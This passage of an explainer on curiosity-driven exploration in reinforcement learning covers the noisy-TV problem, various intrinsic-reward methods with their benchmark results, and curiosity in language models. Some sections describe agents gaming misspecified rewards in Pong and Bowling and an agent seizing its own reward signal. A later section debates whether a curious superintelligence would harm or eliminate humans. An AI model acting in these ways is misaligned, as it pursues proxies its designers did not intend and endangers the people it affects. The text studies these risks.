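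The comparison with a forward model is more relevant to noise. An agent given a bonus for errors in predicting random features of the next observation scored only 400 and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The experiment used "sticky actions", a common setting in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one. Near a doorway, the forward model couldn't predict which room would appear next, so crossing kept producing a bonus. RND doesn't predict the next step, and it avoided this problem.

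A noisy TV can still trap RND, which OpenAI called "immune to the noisy-TV problem". If the television keeps showing new pictures, the predictor may never have trained on anything similar enough to keep its error low. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this in MiniGrid by making one otherwise useless action fill about half of the next observation with random values. RND explored poorly with this noise, though it explored well without it. It also got trapped in Mario and Space Invaders when an extra action replaced the next frame with random photographs.

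### Disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta train five forward models instead of one. The models start from different random weights and learn from different random samples of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$r^i_t = \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\big\lVert f_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[f_\theta(s_t,a_t)] \big\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is the average over the models. In a new room, the models have little data and make different guesses. In front of the ±1 television, they all learn to predict 0. Each prediction is still wrong by 1, but the models agree, so the reward goes to zero.

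They checked this with images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by another 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error kept giving higher rewards for the 1s, while disagreement fell to almost nothing for both. In the maze, disagreement did about as well as prediction error when there was no TV, and better when there was one.

The models take time to agree, though. If each model averaged $n$ independent samples of the ±1 feature, its prediction would have a variance of $1/n$, or 0.1 after ten samples and 0.01 after a hundred. A noisy screen has thousands of pixels, and their variances add up. This may explain why agents using five models resisted the TV in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' MiniGrid test but did not reliably do so in the video games. In Mario, they did considerably worse when the TV showed random pixels instead of photographs.

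### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead estimate the noise and deduct it. Their network predicts both the next observation, $\hat{\mu}_{t+1}$, and how much each part of it will vary, $\hat{\Sigma}_{t+1}$. The reward is

$$r^i_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{\mu}_{t+1} \rVert^2 - \lambda\,\mathrm{Tr}(\hat{\Sigma}_{t+1}),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the predicted variances and $\lambda$ here sets the size of the deduction. For the ±1 television, the network learns to predict a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With $\lambda = 1$ the reward is $1 - 1 = 0$.

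This agent explored MiniGrid almost as well with the TV as without it. It also did better than RND, ICM's features and disagreement in the noisy versions of Mario and Space Invaders. Adding the deduction to inverse dynamics features also got the Bank Heist agent out of its loop.

The method's weakness is that it depends on the network to distinguish noise from other prediction error. The network's variance estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar places, where an explorer needs them most. If it mistakes a new room for a noisy one, the agent gets too little reward for exploring it. The method can also need careful tuning. In MiniGrid with the TV, the agent reached 92 new states when the parameter that controls how readily the network predicts noise was 0.1, but only 5 when it was 1.

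### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy was to reward learning progress, the fall in the model's error. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) writes it as

$$r_t = \log p(s_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},\hat{\theta}_t) - \log p(s_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},\hat{\theta}_{t-1}),$$

the log probability that the model gives to an observation after learning from it, minus the log probability it gave before. Pure noise should pay nothing, because it doesn't make the model any better.

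Pathak and colleagues knew of this idea in 2017 but wrote that there were "no known computationally feasible mechanisms for measuring learning progress". A simple version is easy to compute as the drop in error on a transition after the model trains on it once. But this measure partly rewards memorising noise. Suppose the model predicts 0, the television shows +1, and one training step moves the prediction to 0.1. The error on that frame falls from 0.5 to 0.405, so the agent receives a reward of 0.095, although the next frame is as unpredictable as before.

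What has changed since 2017 is that researchers have found workable estimates that need only one extra network. Hou, An and Du, in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call theirs Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and $\varepsilon_t^{(\tau)}$ is the logarithm of its mean squared error after $\tau$ rounds of training. An error model $g_\phi$ learns from a record of past errors how large the dynamics model's error was, on average, before its latest round of training. The reward is

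$$r^i_t = g_\phi^{(\tau)}(o_t,a_t) - \varepsilon_t^{(\tau)}(o_{t+1}),$$

or expected old error minus current error, where $o$ is an observation. The agent measures the current error before the model trains on that transition, so memorising it earns nothing. For the ±1 television, the squared error is 1 before and after training, both logarithms are 0, and so is the reward. If the squared error for a new room falls from 4 to 2, the reward is $\ln 4 - \ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

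Hou, An and Du also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the reward is at least proportional to the information the model gains, and is zero only when the model gains none. This lower bound doesn't guarantee that a transition that gives the model more information gets a larger reward, although they describe the relationship as monotone.

They tested the method in MountainCar, a simple simulation of a car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra control that freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers. The car's state space (position and speed) is divided into 100 regions, and the table shows the share that each agent visited, with the spread over five runs. EDT and EME are bonuses for observations that differ from earlier ones in the same episode.

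| Method | Without noise (%) | With noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.50 ± 9.08 | 67.04 ± 14.60 |
| Disagreement | 91.22 ± 2.04 | 61.02 ± 5.03 |
| EDT | 82.16 ± 13.57 | 53.52 ± 10.53 |
| EME | 89.16 ± 3.40 | 32.46 ± 11.31 |
| RND | 45.50 ± 14.53 | 28.00 ± 10.10 |
| Noise subtraction | 33.00 ± 12.31 | 13.20 ± 4.62 |
| Inverse dynamics features | 90.92 ± 5.13 | 12.80 ± 3.19 |

Inverse dynamics features go from nearly the best result to the worst when noise is added, as one would expect when the agent's own action triggers the noise. LPM loses the least, but it trails four of the other methods without noise, and its lead over disagreement with noise is well within the spread between runs. In a 3D maze, LPM explored the most with either a noisy wall or action-triggered noise, and came just behind EDT without noise.

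Blad and colleagues object to measuring progress by the fall in error. A network's error can plateau or rise for a while even though the network is still learning, and a reward based on the fall would then be zero or negative. They measure changes in the network's weights instead.

Methods that resist noise can also do well on benchmarks without it. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards in the same kind of agent and measured how useful the resulting world models were for later tasks. Across nine ordinary benchmark settings with no noisy TV, the average gain was 20.1% for RND, 19.8% for disagreement, 17.7% for plain prediction error and 12.8% for ICM. However, success in a noisy environment doesn't guarantee success on these benchmarks. An agent in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) covered the whole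 of a large grid world with a noisy region in it, but its method gained only 0.8% in the same comparison.

### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang start from a broader goal, which is to reduce the model's error on every transition the agent has visited. Over the whole of training, the improvement on one transition is its error at the time of the visit minus its error at the end, because the steps in between cancel out. The agent can't know the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The reward is

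$$r_t = e(s_t,a_t \mid \theta_t) - c_{t+1}(s_t,a_t),$$

where $e$ is the world model's current error and $c_{t+1}$ is the critic's estimate of the error that will remain. (They write the critic as $\phi$, the symbol used for ICM's features above.) The critic trains on the error left over after each update of the world model. It only has to learn how hard a transition is to predict, which is easier than predicting the transition itself, so it can be useful long before the world model is accurate. In this scheme, ICM corresponds to assuming that the remaining error is always zero.

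The test was a grid of 30 × 30 cells. Each cell in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured the world model's average error on the learnable half, over five runs:

| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.736 |
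| Curiosity-Critic | 1.858 |
| RND, shown the agent's position | 2.220 |
| None (random actions) | 2.348 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.939 |
| Visit counts | 5.588 |
| RND, shown the pixels | 6.842 |
| Prediction error | 7.114 |

Curiosity-Critic spent 70.9% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 42.6% for random actions. The two RND results confirm that the method's robustness depends on its input, since it explores well when given the agent's position and fails when given the noise. One-step learning progress did worse than random actions, which Bhaskara and Wang attribute to estimating the remaining error from a single sample.

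The noise was easy to locate in this grid. The world model received the exact position of each cell, and all the noise was on one side, so the critic could learn to separate the halves by location. An agent in Doom would have to recognise noise from images. The grid also has no walls, which is why random actions did so well. Bhaskara and Wang left out disagreement and ICM's learned features to compare only rewards that use a single world model with a fixed representation. They have not yet tried the method on Atari or Doom.

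## What an agent that maximises curiosity pursues

Even a curiosity reward that ignored noise perfectly would not specify what designers want the agent to do. This matters less when curiosity is a bonus on top of extrinsic reward, because the bonus helps the agent find the task's reward and, in a learnable environment, fades afterwards. Without extrinsic reward, curiosity is the whole objective, and no other reward replaces it as it fades.

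### When curiosity and the score agree

Burda and colleagues attributed their curious agents' good Atari scores to game designers, who show players new things as they progress. Dying also earns the agent little curiosity reward, because it sends the agent back to the start of the game, which it has seen so often that it can predict what happens there.

Breakout fits this explanation well. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and each brick earns points. As play continues, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict. Running out of lives restores the full wall, which the agent can already predict. Mario fits too, since moving forward reveals areas whose details the agent can't predict.

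Winning a point in Pong ends the rally, and OpenAI reports that a curious agent playing against the game's built-in opponent tried to prolong the game rather than win. Its episodes kept getting longer while its score levelled off. When a curious agent controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually reached a limit of the emulator, which began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding. Early in training, a curious agent would look like one learning to win, because both need to return the ball. Their behaviour differs only once they are good enough to choose between ending a rally and continuing it.

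A good score can also be misleading, as in Bowling. The curious agent played better than agents trained directly on the score, and OpenAI guesses that it was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes unpredictably after a strike. If so, the agent would have bowled badly had the scoreboard flashed after misses instead. The comparison is also less impressive than it sounds, because the other agents trained on a "clipped" score. Clipping usually means that any gain counts as 1, so those agents may have had little reason to prefer a strike to a single pin.

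In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents can do worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest this may be because the score has little to do with what the agent explores, or because the agent explores badly. They don't establish which reason applies to which game.

Ant, a simulated robot with eight joints, learned something like walking from curiosity alone. The usual reward for this task measures progress along a track, but the curious robot could walk in any direction, so that reward was a poor measure of what it had learned.

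The same kind of reward produced all of these results, so whether curiosity agrees with the task depends mostly on the environment. Burda and colleagues similarly claim only that the two are "perhaps often aligned" in environments designed by humans. There is little reason to expect them to align where nobody has designed the environment so that progress looks new and failure looks familiar.

### What the end-of-episode signal gives away

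In most environments, the learning algorithm receives a signal when an episode ends and then counts all later reward as zero. ICM's reward is a squared error, so it is never negative. An agent that receives the signal therefore has a reason to stay alive even if it isn't learning much, because dying cuts off all future reward. This incentive can be enough to play well. Burda and colleagues note that an agent can get a high score in Breakout if its only reward is 1 for every step it is alive.

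"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" removes the end-of-episode signal so that the agent's estimate of future reward carries on into the next game. Death is then "just another transition", which the agent avoids "only if it is boring".

Suppose the agent discounts future reward by 1% per step and expects a curiosity reward of 0.1 on every step if it stays alive. Its discounted future reward is then 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. With the end-of-episode signal, the agent loses all 10 by dying. Without the signal, it also counts the reward it will get after restarting. If the start of the game gives 0.02 per step, that reward is 2, so the agent loses 8 by dying. If the start gave more curiosity reward than the agent's current location, the agent would gain by dying.

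Agents trained without an end-of-episode signal still avoided death, because dying returned them to the start of the game, which was already familiar. Burda and colleagues say that earlier experiments without extrinsic reward had neglected the effect of this signal. Some of the caution that the 2017 Mario agent learned may therefore have come from the signal rather than from curiosity.

### A goal that changes as the agent learns

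A curiosity reward fades with repetition, unlike a score, which rewards the same achievement equally every time. No particular state can therefore remain the agent's goal. When the agent can't reach anything new, its behaviour may deteriorate, as the Mario agent's did on Level 3.

Burda and colleagues partly offset the fading of the reward by dividing it by a running estimate of how much total rewards vary. This estimate shrinks as rewards do, so a small surprise late in training can count for as much as a larger one did earlier. The agent then keeps pursuing the least predictable thing available, even if there is little left to learn.

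Training without extrinsic reward removes the designer's definition of success, but the designer still influences which surprises the agent is rewarded for by choosing the features. If the encoder leaves out other vehicles, the agent gets no reward for discovering how they behave. A change in a game's score can be rewarding only if it appears on the screen and is hard to predict.

### Agents that seek knowledge

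One way to study curiosity as a goal is to imagine an agent that learns perfectly, so that the limits of neural networks don't matter. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely and optimally. The agent considers many possible environments and updates the probability of each as it makes observations.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes two versions. An entropy-seeking agent looks for observations that are hard to predict. An information-seeking agent looks for observations that change its beliefs about which environment it is in. If $w(\nu)$ is the probability it gives to environment $\nu$ before an observation and $w'(\nu)$ the probability afterwards, the information gain is

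$$IG = \sum_\nu w'(\nu)\log\frac{w'(\nu)}{w(\nu)}.$$

Suppose there are two possible environments, each with probability 1/2. In one, a lever turns on a light, and in the other it does nothing. Pulling the lever once reveals which environment the agent is in, a gain of $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, and pulling it again gains nothing. A television that shows +1 or −1 at random behaves the same way in both environments, so watching it leaves the probabilities at 1/2 and gains no information. But each frame has 1 bit of entropy, so the entropy-seeking agent would value the television forever.

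ICM is closer to the entropy-seeking agent, since it rewards the error itself. Orseau's 2011 agent had the same weakness, and in a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he said it might stare at a detuned television forever. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) showed that the information-seeking version does not mistake noise for information. It also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps and, they write, learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

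The result about traps depends on rewarding the agent for learning rather than for accuracy. An agent rewarded only for accurate predictions could enter a place where every observation is the same and predict perfectly from then on. An information-seeking agent has no reason to go there, because there is nothing to learn.

Orseau also argues in the interview that an agent can fake reward but not knowledge. An agent that gains control of its reward signal can set it to the maximum, but it can't learn anything by showing itself what it already knows.

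Thorough exploration can still be dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that maximise extrinsic reward and are guaranteed, in any computable environment, to eventually approach the best performance possible from their current position. They proved that such an agent must try everything repeatedly if the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever.

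The proof starts with an agent that stops trying some action after, say, ten attempts. Another possible environment has looked identical so far, but in it an eleventh attempt would lead to maximal reward forever. The agent behaves the same way in both environments, so it misses this reward and the guarantee fails. For the guarantee to hold, the agent can never permanently stop trying the action.

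If an action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For 1,000 attempts, it is at most about 0.004%. In the long run, the agent is either destroyed or, in Cohen and colleagues' term, incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer destroy itself. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, so he didn't meet the standard of exploration that these agents meet.

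The theorem does not apply directly to ICM, which has no such guarantee, or to an agent that seeks only information. Orseau's agent can weigh what it would learn from a risky action against what it could no longer learn afterwards. But the theorem undermines the idea that more exploration is always better. The problem is easy to miss in games, where the agent can start again after a fatal mistake.

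Cohen and colleagues propose a safer agent, Mentee, which lets a mentor, who could be a human, choose its exploratory actions. Its safety therefore depends on the mentor's judgement. Mentee asks the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking.

### Would a maximally curious AI spare humans?

Elon Musk argued in 2023, while discussing his company xAI, that superintelligent AI would probably be safest if it were "maximally curious", because "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He repeated the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, saying that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops.

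The argument works only if developers can give an AI this goal. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander objects that many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. An AI might pass every test of curiosity but care only about things that already exist. It might then stop people from having children, because children would make the world more complicated. Bowling is a small example of how behaviour can mislead, since the agent would seem to want to win if we saw only its scores. Musk grants that the AI may not keep to its mission, but thinks trying is better than not trying.

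Humans must also be more interesting than anything the AI could replace them with, but Musk mostly compares them with rocks. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that humans may be less interesting than what the AI could turn them into. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would make room for only a few more identical robots and would lose the information associated with it. The point about information is his strongest, because an AI can't study something it has destroyed. But Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that the robots need not be identical.

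What the agent pursues also depends on how "interesting" is defined. If it means hard to predict, random noise is more interesting than humans. Schmidhuber favoured an AI that looks for simple explanations of what it observes, and argued that it would be fascinated by humans and protective of them. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply to him at a 2009 conference. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could build devices that generate complicated data from a short hidden number, then reveal the number, and could repeat this over and over without any humans. If a 100-bit number generates a million bits of data, revealing it replaces a million bits with 100 bits and a short program.

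Even if the AI did find humans interesting, it might not treat them well. Alexander points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually harms the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer as an experiment, or scan everyone and study simulations instead. Musk counters that humans have created protected areas for chimpanzees. But humans care about more than curiosity, and Patel notes that they haven't tried to expand the chimpanzees' territory.

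Finally, the AI's interest would have to last, which Schmidhuber himself doubts. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he says that AIs will be fascinated by life at first but will lose interest once they understand it, and will then find other AIs more interesting. Musk could answer that humanity keeps changing, but that would hold the AI's interest only as long as the AI can learn more from those changes than from the alternatives.

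An AI that values learning gains nothing from making the world easier to predict. This weakens Mowshowitz's objection to Musk, which is that the easiest way to answer "where will humanity go?" is to make the answer "nowhere". That solution would appeal to an AI that wants accurate predictions. Curiosity might give an AI a reason to study humans before destroying them. It does not give the AI a reason to let them live well, or to keep them once something else is more informative.

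### Goals that an agent sets for itself

ICM's reward depends on the agent's own knowledge, but the agent doesn't choose explicit goals. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks how an agent could create its own goals. In this proposal, the agent selects a goal using a higher-level objective, called a "subjective function", and then learns to reach that goal, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

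Gershman's main example also uses prediction error, but the error concerns reward rather than observations. For a goal $g$, the agent has an estimate $\hat{V}_g$ of the future reward it will get. If it would really get $V_g$, the goal's appeal is

$$U_g = V_g - \hat{V}_g.$$

Suppose the agent estimates a goal's value at 0.3 but could achieve 0.8. The goal's appeal is the difference, 0.5. Once the agent learns the goal's true value, the appeal falls to 0 and the agent moves on. If the agent instead estimates a goal at 0.6 when its true value is 0.2, the appeal is −0.4, so the agent avoids it. ICM squares its errors, so it doesn't distinguish between good and bad surprises.

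This rule is hard to cheat, because an agent that decided everything was rewarding would soon expect the reward, and the appeal would fall to zero. But avoiding bad surprises makes the agent less curious in one respect, because it has a reason to avoid information that would correct its optimism. Gershman considers this realistic, since people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing.

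The proposal is not yet a practical algorithm. The agent has to anticipate which goals will turn out better than it expects, and Gershman leaves open how well this would work with very many possible goals. The designer also still chooses the rule the agent uses to select its goals.

### Curiosity in language models

Researchers have also used curiosity rewards to train language models. Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), a 2025 method by Dai, Song and colleagues, gives a bonus based on perplexity, which measures how unlikely a model considers a piece of text. For a response of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$, it is

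$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big).$$

The perplexity is 2 if the model gave every token a probability of 1/2, and 10 if it gave every token a probability of 1/10. The bonus therefore favours responses that are unusual for the model.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-authored, argues that perplexity does not measure curiosity in the original sense. ICM compares a prediction with what happens after the agent acts, whereas perplexity depends only on the model's own output. A model can write an unusual response without learning anything about the world.

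They make a similar criticism of language model agents in general. Such agents can run commands and read the results, but the model's weights normally stay fixed while it works. New information changes the model's input but not the model itself. They propose reserving the word "curious" for systems that meet four conditions, with a fifth for open-ended curiosity:

1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
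2. Its predictions improve during the current episode because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have left the model's context, the text it can currently take into account.
5. The agent chooses for itself what to investigate.

An agent studying a new material might generate many varied hypotheses and test them in an arbitrary order. Amayuelas and colleagues call this stochastic exploration. A curious agent would instead predict the result of each possible experiment under competing hypotheses, run the most informative experiment, and use the result to choose the next.

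Amayuelas and colleagues discuss three alternative views. One is that a language model already learns from its context, because its predictions can improve as it reads more. They largely accept this for the first two conditions, but reply that the model does not choose actions to learn, and that the improvement is lost once the context is gone. Another is that agents with tools already interact with their environment. They reply that interaction isn't enough, and cite a study in which agents discovered useful information but failed to act on it.

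The third view is that reinforcement learning does update a model's weights. They reply that these updates usually happen between training episodes, too late to affect what the agent investigates in the current one. The same standard would exclude a trained ICM agent whose weights no longer change. During training, ICM appears to meet the first four conditions but not the fifth, because its designers decided that it should predict the features of the next observation.

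This dispute is partly about what to call curiosity, and a perplexity bonus can be useful whatever its name. Amayuelas and colleagues agree that varied output can broaden a search and make a system more robust. But their conditions can also be tested. For the third, researchers can offer an agent two actions equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. That preference should disappear when they remove the curiosity reward.

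Some language model systems come close to meeting all the conditions. WorldLLM keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them as it observes results, and chooses actions using a curiosity reward. Prediction error worked best as that reward, while learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery chooses its own questions without a research goal from its users, and rewards experiments that change the model's belief in a hypothesis. It comes closest to meeting the fifth condition, although humans still supply the datasets.
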